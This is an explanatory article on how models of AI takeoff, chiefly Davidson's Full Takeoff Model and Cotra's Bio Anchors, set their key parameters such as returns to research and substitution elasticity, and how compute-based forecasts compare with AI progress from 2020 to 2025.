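# Calibrating models of AI takeoff with historical data on AI progress

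## The feedback loop and the numbers it needs

AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long it would last and whether it would happen at all. Several formal models of takeoff rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and these do more of the research or do it better. The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965 and wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Economists who have since modeled the loop mathematically are less sure. In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress can slow even after a laboratory automates all its research, because each further improvement is harder to achieve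 than the last or because some input that the machines cannot supply runs short.

Whether progress speeds up or fades in such a model depends on a few numbers. There is no historical record of fully automated AI research, so modellers calibrate these numbers by choosing values that agree with data on past progress, staff and spending, or with someone else's estimates. The outcome depends mostly on two of them, the return to research effort and how well AI labour can substitute for the computing power that research also uses.

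### Efficiency, effective compute and effort

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computing power that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's score with half the computing power, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Growth rates are easier to handle in log points per year, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A 700-fold gain over seven years is 0.94 log points a year, somewhat less than the 1.10 that corresponds to tripling every year.

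Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by A. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about 13.5-fold a year, or 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60 in log terms. This figure excludes gains made after the main training run, such as those from tool use and better prompting. Anthropic informally estimates that these gains contribute a further threefold increase a year, and including them would double the growth rate of A in log terms. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts these gains as software, along with training algorithms and better ways of using computing power when a model runs.

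Research effort, R, is the combined input to AI research. It has three parts: people, experimental compute (the computing power used for research experiments, as distinct from final training runs) and AI labour, which is the work done by trained models. AI labour depends on inference compute, the computing power that runs those models. Combining the three parts into one number is a strong assumption because it means, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, that every input acts on the existing stock of algorithms in the same way. Without this assumption, though, a record of what human researchers achieved would have no bearing on what AI researchers will achieve, and most of the calibrations could not be done.

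### The Jones equation

The equation that links R to A comes from the economics of growth. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that prediction inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries and proposed a modified model. In the notation of the AI literature, and leaving out a constant of proportionality, its law for the growth of ideas is

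dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the stock of them grows. A constant research staff produces constant exponential growth if β is zero, but a shrinking percentage gain each year if β is above zero. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes two opposing forces behind β. Past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. But they may also make new ideas harder to find, as each fish caught from a pond with a limited stock makes the next one harder to catch. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to A as A grows, but not enough to maintain its percentage growth rate. If β is above 1, each researcher adds less to A as A grows.

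λ concerns researchers who work at the same moment. If twice as many people produced twice as many ideas, λ would be 1. Usually some of them duplicate each other's work, or the additional recruits are less able, so λ falls below 1. Economists call this stepping on toes.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the return to research. When cumulative research effort doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times. This is easiest to see when λ = 1, because integrating the equation then shows that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative effort, so A grows as cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. For other values of λ, this interpretation of r also holds as long as effort has been growing exponentially.

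### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Every doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of R, again without constants, gives

g_A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β (r > 1), the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates on its own. If the two are equal (r = 1), the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller (r < 1), A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

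As an invented example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians say that such a solution diverges in finite time. No real technology does that, so something outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration. When r is just above 1, the acceleration is slow at first.

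*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. In this case, AI progress accelerates through better software alone, while hardware stays constant. Holding hardware constant makes the test for acceleration more demanding. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that a growing stock of chips would let research effort rise faster than A, and progress could then accelerate at values of r below 1.

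In other respects the derivation makes generous assumptions. It treats A as the efficiency with which AI systems do research, whereas the historical data mostly measure the efficiency of training them, and a method that halves the cost of training a model need not halve the cost of running it. Cunningham and colleagues replace the simple threshold with a longer condition, under which progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: r, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. The simple threshold is the special case in which the last two multiply to 1.

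### Measuring r from two growth rates

Estimating β and λ one at a time takes long and detailed records. Their ratio is far easier to get. Along a balanced growth path, where effort and efficiency each grow at a constant rate, g_A does not change. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives log g_A = λ log R − β log A, and differentiating with respect to time gives

0 = λ · g_R − β · g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Rearranged, this is r = λ/β = g_A / g_R. Two averages are enough.

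If efficiency grows by 1.10 log points a year (a tripling) and effort grows by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), then r = 1.10/0.86, or about 1.28. Each doubling of cumulative effort then multiplies efficiency by 2^1.28, or about 2.4, and software progress would speed up under full automation. This result is sensitive to the assumed growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues also use a tripling of efficiency, but because they lack better data, they assume that effort triples too, which makes r exactly 1.

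*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the method. It compared research input with research output across the American economy, mainly by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate of A divided by the number of effective researchers. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so equipment and less able researchers are counted at their market value. In the best-known case, computer chips, transistor density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

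Ideas run out unusually slowly in chips. Research productivity there fell so quickly because firms added so many researchers. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of A. For chips, β is about 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2, the lowest positive value in their table. For the American economy, it is about 5 per cent divided by 1.5 per cent, or more than 3. Since they set λ to 1, r is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy.

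An r of 5 for transistor density cannot be compared with an r of 0.3 for economic productivity, because a doubling means something different in each. The threshold at 1 applies only if A is measured in units that feed one for one into research effort.

The economy-wide case also shows how the ratio of growth rates can misestimate r away from the balanced path. American research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year from the 1930s on, so the plain ratio gives an r of about 0.35. But economic growth was slowing, so research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year, faster than effort rose. Allowing for that lowers r to about 0.29. In general, the ratio overstates r when progress is slowing and understates it when progress is speeding up. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the ratio the naive method and recommend it for rough estimates. They show that it also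 works reasonably well off the balanced path if effort has risen throughout and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small.

A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as research effort. In the chip data, effort grows by 4.8 per cent a year when Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, and by 13.6 per cent when they follow Intel alone. The implied r is about 7 with the first measure and 2.6 with the second. New fields are especially prone to this problem because a narrow measure of effort starts from a low base and so grows faster than a broad one.

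AI research also has several inputs that grow at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues average the inputs' growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reason that a laboratory that minimises its costs will buy each input until another dollar on any of them adds the same amount of research, so spending shares measure how much each input matters. Laboratories do not publish those shares. In the paper's growth estimates, staff at the leading companies at least doubles each year (0.69 log points) and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold (1.19). With efficiency tripling, putting all the weight on staff would give an r of 1.59, and putting it all on chips would give 0.92. Whether r is above or below the threshold therefore depends on the unpublished shares.

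### When one input runs short

Spending shares describe how inputs combine today. They are a poor guide to a laboratory in which AI labour has multiplied a thousandfold while the chips for experiments have not. For that, modellers use a constant-elasticity production function,

R = [a · L^ρ + (1−a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour, human or artificial, E is experimental compute, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), expresses how readily one input replaces the other. At one extreme the inputs are perfect substitutes: σ is infinite, R is a weighted sum of L and E, and enough labour makes up for any lack of chips. The other extreme is fixed proportions, with σ at zero. There R equals whichever input is scarcer, once each has suitable units, and if every idea needs a week on the cluster, more researchers only lengthen the queue. Between the extremes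 the dividing line is σ = 1. Below it the scarcer input holds back output, so a fixed supply of experimental compute puts a ceiling on R and with it a cap on the speed of software progress. Above it there is no such ceiling.

Epoch AI regards this as a main weakness of the simple threshold. If progress depends on experiments as well as thinking, and better software does little to reduce the compute that experiments need, then the condition r > 1 overstates the case for acceleration. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, as one would expect if researchers depended on new chips to find new algorithms. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress has also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. Both arguments may be partly right. The answer depends on how much experimental work an idea requires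 once researchers have found the easy ones, which σ alone does not determine.

### Fitting, borrowing and choosing

How much trust a parameter in a takeoff model deserves depends partly on how its value was chosen. One way is to fit it, which means estimating it from data on the process the model describes. Erdil and colleagues explain that the Jones equation with its constant has three unknowns, so fitting it requires at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy. Even a long series may not be enough. In practice, they often find that no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

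Borrowing means taking the value from another field. Epoch AI borrows from computer chess because the developers of a leading chess program kept unusually complete records, but it adds the condition that AI research must resemble building chess engines. That condition is substantial, given that estimates of β for corn alone range from 4.5 to 7.2 in the crop data of Bloom and colleagues, depending on which research they count.

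The remaining parameters are set by judgement. λ is usually one of them, because the ratio of growth rates gives r but not λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because their wage adjustment already allows for less able recruits and partly because economists have not agreed on a better figure. This choice does not affect whether they find that research productivity is falling, but in a takeoff model it affects how quickly growth accelerates. With r at 1.28, progress accelerates under full automation whatever the value of λ, but each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 16 per cent if λ is 1 and by 8 per cent if λ is 0.5.

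## Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy using some parameters fitted to data, some borrowed from other work and some set by judgment. Davidson presented it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The model extends Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI. Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would keep improving at a steady rate. In Davidson's model, the rate of improvement depends on research effort, and AI systems contribute to that effort well before they can do everything a person can.

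### How the model measures takeoff

Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything a worker could do remotely, as well as the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that employers could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI systems in place of everyone who does the task.

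The measure concerns what AI could do if deployed, not its actual effect on the economy. Davidson calls the 20 per cent starting point "fairly arbitrary". It corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

### The loop, step by step

The simulation advances in short time steps. Each step starts from the largest training run in the world:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

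A FLOP is a floating-point operation, the basic unit of computing work. Software here is algorithmic efficiency, A, set to 1 in 2020.

The size of this run determines which tasks AI can do. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20 per cent of tasks after a run of 10^32 FLOP and all of them after a run of 10^36 FLOP, both measured at 2020 efficiency. Davidson interpolates between the two. The model then checks whether there are enough chips to run the AI workers, but chip supply is rarely the limiting factor.

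Automated tasks then raise output in three places. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* explains the mechanism with a simplified version for software research:

R = L^(1−f) · C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. The growth rate of research effort is therefore (1−f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. If C grows by 1.00 log point a year and L by 0.25, AI contributes as much to that growth as hiring does once f reaches 0.2. Davidson thinks a threshold of 0.35 is more realistic because of bottlenecks.

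These bottlenecks come from the constant-elasticity function that the full model uses, with tasks as the inputs. Suppose AI automates a fraction x of tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1−x). AI can then do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did, but with σ below 1 this extra work has a limited effect. The most that automation can multiply output by is

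1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes σ about 0.67 and the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks then raises output between 2-fold and 8-fold, and automating three quarters between 4-fold and 64-fold. AI never performs some tasks because they need physical capital: machinery in the economy, laboratory equipment in hardware research, and experimental compute in software research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without additional capital would raise world output about 6-fold and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold.

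The gains feed into the next time step. Higher output pays for more chips, and more research effort improves hardware and software according to the Jones equation, with a separate r for each. Both values of r fall towards zero as the technologies approach physical limits. The software loop is faster because better software can run immediately on every existing chip, while factories must first manufacture better chips.

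The model assumes that once AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, governments and companies "wake up" to its value, and spending on chips and research starts to grow faster.

### Where the numbers come from

The table lists the main parameters. Growth rates are in log points per year, and the last column gives each parameter's rank in Davidson's list of the seven that most affect the length of takeoff.

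| Parameter | Best guess | Basis | How set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation | 10^36 FLOP at 2020 efficiency | Bio Anchors median, multiplied by ten | Borrowed, then adjusted | 1 |
| Gap between the 20% and 100% requirements | 10,000-fold | AI benchmarks, games, brain sizes | Judged | 2 |
| Penalty for parallel research (λ) | about 2/3 | Davidson's estimate | Judged | 3 |
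| Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 | Image-recognition efficiency and counts of authors | Fitted, then halved | 4 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | about 0.67 | Loosely related economic evidence | Judged | 6 |
| Returns to hardware research (r) | 5.2 | Graphics-chip prices and semiconductor research spending | Fitted | below 7 |
| Growth in spending on chips after wake-up | 0.22 | Wartime munitions, chip-makers' growth | Judged | below 7 |
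| Growth in hardware research after wake-up | 0.17 | Post-war American research, chip companies | Judged | below 7 |
| Growth in software research after wake-up | 0.25 | Recent growth of the field | Judged | below 7 |

Bio Anchors put the median requirement at 10^35 FLOP for AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Davidson multiplied this by ten because automating every cognitive task is harder.

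Evidence on the gap is indirect. Extrapolated trends suggest that language models will solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others. Brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap. People with 10 per cent larger brains score about 4.5 points higher on IQ tests, and if that relationship held far outside the human range, a tenfold larger brain would add about 110 points. On that basis, 10 to 100 times more training compute might be enough to go from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks. Davidson weighted these and other considerations to reach a gap of 10,000 times, and regards anything from 10 times to 100 million times as plausible.

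The data are best for hardware. Between 2006 and 2022, the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips grew by 0.28 a year, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 0.054, which gives an r of 5.2. For chips of all kinds, Davidson found an r of 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018.

The software estimate is less reliable, and it matters more because it is close to the threshold of 1. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 0.52 a year. For research effort, Davidson relied on a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, which counts researchers who publish machine-learning papers and weights them by national salaries. It implies that research effort in computer vision grew by 0.20 a year, so the ratio of efficiency growth to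 effort growth is about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who argued that researchers get quick feedback on a standard image test and would progress more slowly towards something nobody has built before.

Each of these choices could change the conclusion. In Besiroglu's data, effort in language processing grows by 0.36 a year. Dividing the same efficiency trend by 0.36 would give an r of 1.4. Halving that would give 0.7, which is too low for a software intelligence explosion. But Davidson suspects that the author counts exaggerate the growth of research, and correcting for that would raise r.

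Davidson describes the investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The documents are also inconsistent about how quickly the largest training run's share of the world's chips would grow. Davidson describes this share as tripling every year, which is 1.10 log points, but the totals use 0.72 or 0.75, roughly a doubling.

### Results

A calculation that assumes no automation puts takeoff at about 8 years, because effective compute grows roughly 10,000-fold in that time. The full model has more bottlenecks and gives 12 years if AI does none of the work. Letting AI automate research and production shortens this to 5 years.

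Davidson and Epoch AI then ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws. They sampled each parameter between a conservative and an aggressive value, with correlations between some parameters. They rejected draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI and chip research.

| Run | Full automation, median year | Takeoff, median | Takeoff, 10th to 90th percentile |
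|---|---|---|---|
| Single run with best guesses | 2044 | about 5 years | – |
| Monte Carlo in the report | 2043 | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| The same with a lower training requirement | 2034 | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Monte Carlo on the model's website | 2045 | 3.6 years | – |

The Monte Carlo takeoff figures include only simulations in which full automation arrives before 2100. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* does not explain why its medians differ from the report's. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the model as still under development, so the two sets of medians may come from different versions of the code.

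The median takeoff in the Monte Carlo simulation is shorter than the takeoff in the best-guess run for two reasons. Rejecting draws that contradict the present reduces the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, which shortens takeoff to about 4 years. The simulation also allows for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens it by about another year. Most takeoffs of less than a year occur when the gap is small and a developer can cross it quickly by using a larger share of the world's existing chips.

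The loop continues after takeoff ends. In one illustration, 20,000 researchers today need about two years, or 40,000 researcher-years of work, to double algorithmic efficiency. If a doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time of full automation, 100 million AI researchers could do those 4 million researcher-years in less than a month. Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is more likely than not at that stage, although a shortage of experimental compute could prevent it.

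### Which parameters matter most

To rank the parameters, Davidson and Epoch AI moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Two of the seven ranked parameters are missing from the table of parameters. The fifth is how much more easily AI can automate research than the rest of the economy, and the seventh is how far a model can make up for less training by thinking longer about each task.

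In the model, lowering the median training requirement 100,000-fold, to about 10^31 FLOP, shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years and brings full automation forward by almost a decade. This effect is large partly because the requirement limits the gap. If full automation needs only 1,000 times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap cannot be 10,000-fold. A lower requirement also leaves developers more room to expand their share of the world's chips.

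Without automation, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so each further factor of ten in the gap adds roughly two years to takeoff, or less once AI speeds up research. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI reaches the 20 per cent mark earlier and so starts helping with research earlier.

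The effect of easier research automation depends on how much research AI is doing when takeoff begins. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, puts the speed-up of AI research at about 1.3-fold if AI has automated 20 per cent of research tasks by then, and 1.8-fold if it has automated 40 per cent. For software returns and thinking time, the reported effects are on the date of full automation, not the length of takeoff. Using an r of 2.5 for software would bring that date forward by about three years, and letting models trade training for thinking time would bring it forward by about five.

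Parameters based on historical data account for little of this influence. Of the seven, Davidson fitted only software returns to a record of research effort and results, and the final value is half the fitted one. λ, which Davidson set by judgement, ranks third because it affects the delay between faster growth in research spending and faster progress. Hardware returns, which have the longest record, are not among the seven, probably because they depend on cumulative spending, which responds slowly to changes in annual spending. If growth in annual spending rose from 5 to 17 per cent, growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10 per cent, longer than most of the simulated takeoffs.

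The ranking is rough, and Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of a draft objected that a parameter's effect may depend on the values of the others, so varying one parameter at a time around the best guesses can mislead. The reviewer asked for each parameter's effect to be averaged over all possible values of the others, and for the interactions between pairs of parameters.

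### Objections and replies

The same reviewer thought Davidson had probably underestimated the gap. Takeoff depends on the distance between the easiest and the hardest tasks for AI, and progress within one field, such as Go, is little evidence of that distance. Comparisons of brain size give a lower limit at best, and lower limits should not be averaged, because only the highest one matters. Davidson accepts that such comparisons understate the gap, since AI is much better at some tasks than at others, but still gives them weight. If the reviewer is right, takeoff would be slower than the model predicts.

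A more technical objection would imply faster progress. The model multiplies hardware by software, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale. The reviewer pointed to measurements of two designs for language models, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The computing power an LSTM needs to match a transformer rises as the 1.18th power of the transformer's, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale, by a factor of about 150 between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. An efficiency gain measured on small image classifiers could therefore greatly understate the gain for the largest models. Davidson acknowledges that some algorithms save more in large runs, but keeps the halved estimate.

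The reviewer also criticised the model's lack of a delay between developing AI and using it. Growth that accelerates without limit requires this delay to shrink towards zero. Davidson expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no customers to object. To account for other delays and the work of gathering data, Davidson's personal forecast generally lengthens takeoff by about 30 per cent. It also adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities that the model cannot represent. The resulting median is still 3 years, with a 10 per cent chance of more than 20 years.

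Other readers doubted that economists' equations for research are reliable enough to forecast anything. Davidson replied that the obvious alternative, extending past trends, would give wrong forecasts as soon as research effort grew faster than before. Davidson added that the simulations allow for error by drawing software returns from a range of 0.8 to 5. Davidson concedes that the model leaves out companies' incentives to invest, which Epoch AI's later GATE model includes.

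The draft's reviewer proposed testing the model by starting it in 2012 and seeing how well it predicted the next ten years of AI progress. The reviewer admitted that Davidson had probably chosen some parameters with that decade in mind, but said the test would still be "better than nothing".

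## Compute-based forecasts against 2020 to 2025

Forecasts based on effective compute have been public long enough for a partial test. Cotra's Bio Anchors report is the clearest case because she finished it in 2020 and could not have fitted it to data from the next five years. Davidson's model came out in 2023 but reused several of Cotra's numbers.

Comparing a compute-based forecast with the record can check its inputs (spending, chips and algorithms), its assumption about how much capability a given amount of effective compute produces, and its feedback loop, in which AI contributes to AI research. The 2020 to 2025 record has good data on the inputs but limited data on capability. It barely tests the feedback loop, because people did nearly all the research in those years.

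### Cotra's forecast

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra estimated how much computing power this would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected when someone could pay for it. Cotra based the estimate on several comparisons with biology, called "anchors", and gave each a weight.

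| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP at 2020 efficiency) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing by one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 65% for the three horizons together |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | – |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | – |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
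| Computing by all nervous systems over evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days, and long ones up to about 32 years. The remaining 10 per cent of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency every 2 to 3 years, each up to a limit. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. The resulting median date was about 2050, with an 8 per cent chance before 2030. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which announced the work, that many inputs "aren't pinned down well".

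### The inputs

| Forecast | Quantity | Assumed | Recorded | Error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Cost of the largest training run, 2025 | $1 billion | about $0.4 billion | 2.5 too high |
| Cotra | FLOP per dollar, 2020 | 10^17 | nearly 10^18 | nearly 10 too low |
| Cotra | Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.02 too low per year |
| Cotra | Largest training run, 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.25 too low |
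| Cotra | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.32 | 3 | 2.3 too low per year |
| Davidson | Growth in spending on the largest run | 2.6 | 2.6 | none |
| Davidson | Growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.26 | 1.35 | 1.07 too low per year |
| Davidson | Growth in training compute | 3.2 | 5 | 1.6 too low per year |
| Davidson | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.37 | 3 | 2.2 too low per year |

Growth rates in the table are yearly factors, so 1.32 means 32 per cent more each year. Davidson's rates are those that apply after wake-up. The historical data on training compute come from Epoch AI, which estimates that it has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6, and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run. The figures for spending and chip prices are Epoch AI's estimates from early 2025. The $0.4 billion figure is for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

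Cotra's five-year forecast of the largest training run was accurate to within a factor of 1.25, but two mistakes partly cancelled out. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra concluded that the forecast's figure for FLOP per dollar in 2020 had been almost ten times too low. At the corrected price, $1 billion would have bought almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, about eight times the largest known run. But developers appear to have spent less than $1 billion on any single run.

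Davidson's growth rate for spending matches the record, but the simulation applies it only after wake-up. Before then, the default settings have spending on the largest run growing only about 1.9-fold a year. Training compute also grew faster than spending and chip prices can explain, since 2.6-fold growth from spending and 1.35-fold from cheaper chips multiply to only 3.5-fold a year. Part of the difference is that developers kept their chips training for longer. Scott Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that neither forecast allowed for this.

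Cotra's most serious error was in algorithmic progress. Over five years, Cotra's rate gives a 4-fold gain in efficiency, while tripling every year gives a 243-fold gain. Cotra's assumptions put the effective compute of the largest training run in 2025 about 76 times too low, and algorithms account for a factor of 61. Alexander puts expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year and actual growth at 10.7-fold. The expected rate depends on the period, however, because the jump to $1 billion in spending implies growth of about 5.6-fold a year from the language model GPT-3 in 2020 to 2025, while Cotra's rates for later years imply only 2.5-fold.

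Cotra had spent less time on algorithms than on any other input. Cotra's main evidence was the AlexNet study that Davidson also used, in which efficiency grew 1.68-fold a year. Cotra reduced this to about 1.32, for the same reason that later led Davidson to halve r. In log points per year, the recorded rate is 1.10, the AlexNet rate 0.52 and Cotra's rate 0.28. About 70 per cent of the error therefore came from the choice of data and 30 per cent from the reduction. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's level of performance was an easy target and researchers had already found the simple ways to reach it more efficiently, while the hardest tasks still left a lot of room for improvement.

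### How far one input moves the date

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation isolates the effect of algorithmic progress. It starts from a 2025 training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, lets spending and chip prices follow Cotra's assumptions without limits, and uses Cotra's median requirement of 10^35 FLOP. Only the growth of algorithmic efficiency differs between the rows.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain from 2020 to 2025 | Year the largest run meets the requirement |
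|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (Cotra) | 4-fold | 2045 |
| 1.68 (AlexNet, unadjusted) | 13-fold | 2040 |
| 3 (recorded) | 243-fold | 2033 |

Replacing this one assumption brings the date forward by about 12 years. Even the first row's date is earlier than Cotra's published median, because the full model limits spending and algorithmic gains and allows that no anchor may be high enough. Keeping the limit on algorithmic gains would make the shift smaller. The last row also assumes that efficiency keeps tripling every year until 2033, and five years of data are not enough to be sure that it will.

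Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, modified Cotra's code so that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years. The median moved from about 2052 to 2036. Faster algorithmic progress explains only part of this shift, since Hobbhahn also cut the computing power a model needs relative to a brain about 30-fold and gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. Hobbhahn also assumed slower progress in chips, which pushed the median later, but subsequently withdrew that change because it ignored the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers now use. Even Hobbhahn's aggressive version, with a median of 2032, has efficiency doubling every 1 to 1.3 years, which is slower than tripling every year (doubling about every 7.6 months).

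In 2023, Davidson estimated that a more aggressive assumption about software would bring full automation forward by 2 to 5 years in the model. Most measurements at the time suggested doubling times of 1 to 2 years. Alexander cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox that puts full automation in about 2030, and attributes the change to updated growth rates. But the updated rates for computing power and algorithms together only move the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. This second change concerns how much capability a given amount of computing power produces, which is much harder to check than a growth rate.

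Some critics had noticed how much depended on a few growth rates. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's complicated model depended on one or two parameters, chiefly the continued improvement of chips, and questioned the thin evidence on algorithms. Hobbhahn objected that the model used single values for the growth of chips and algorithms instead of ranges. Its spread of dates therefore left out much of the uncertainty about those rates. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

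### From effective compute to capability

At the recorded rate of algorithmic progress, Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This exceeds the lifetime anchor's median, yet no transformative model had appeared by the end of 2025. That counts against the lifetime anchor, which had only 5 per cent of the weight. The next anchor, the short-horizon network, and Davidson's threshold of 10^32 FLOP for automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks are both almost 1,000 times higher than Grok 4's effective compute. Data up to 2025 therefore do not test most of the assumed link between effective compute and capability.

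Cotra's framework also made few predictions about weaker systems that could be checked in the meantime. Cotra compared making such predictions to guessing how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for it over millennia.

Cotra's own review in 2022 changed the requirement for transformative AI more than the inputs. It moved the median from about 2050 to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. The most important reason was that Cotra now thought automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help automate the rest of science. Such systems would not need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, which made short horizons more plausible. Cotra admitted to having given the input trends little thought and wanted future models to derive progress from research effort, as Davidson's does. The listed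 reasons did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, although a reader asked about newer data that suggested a doubling every year.

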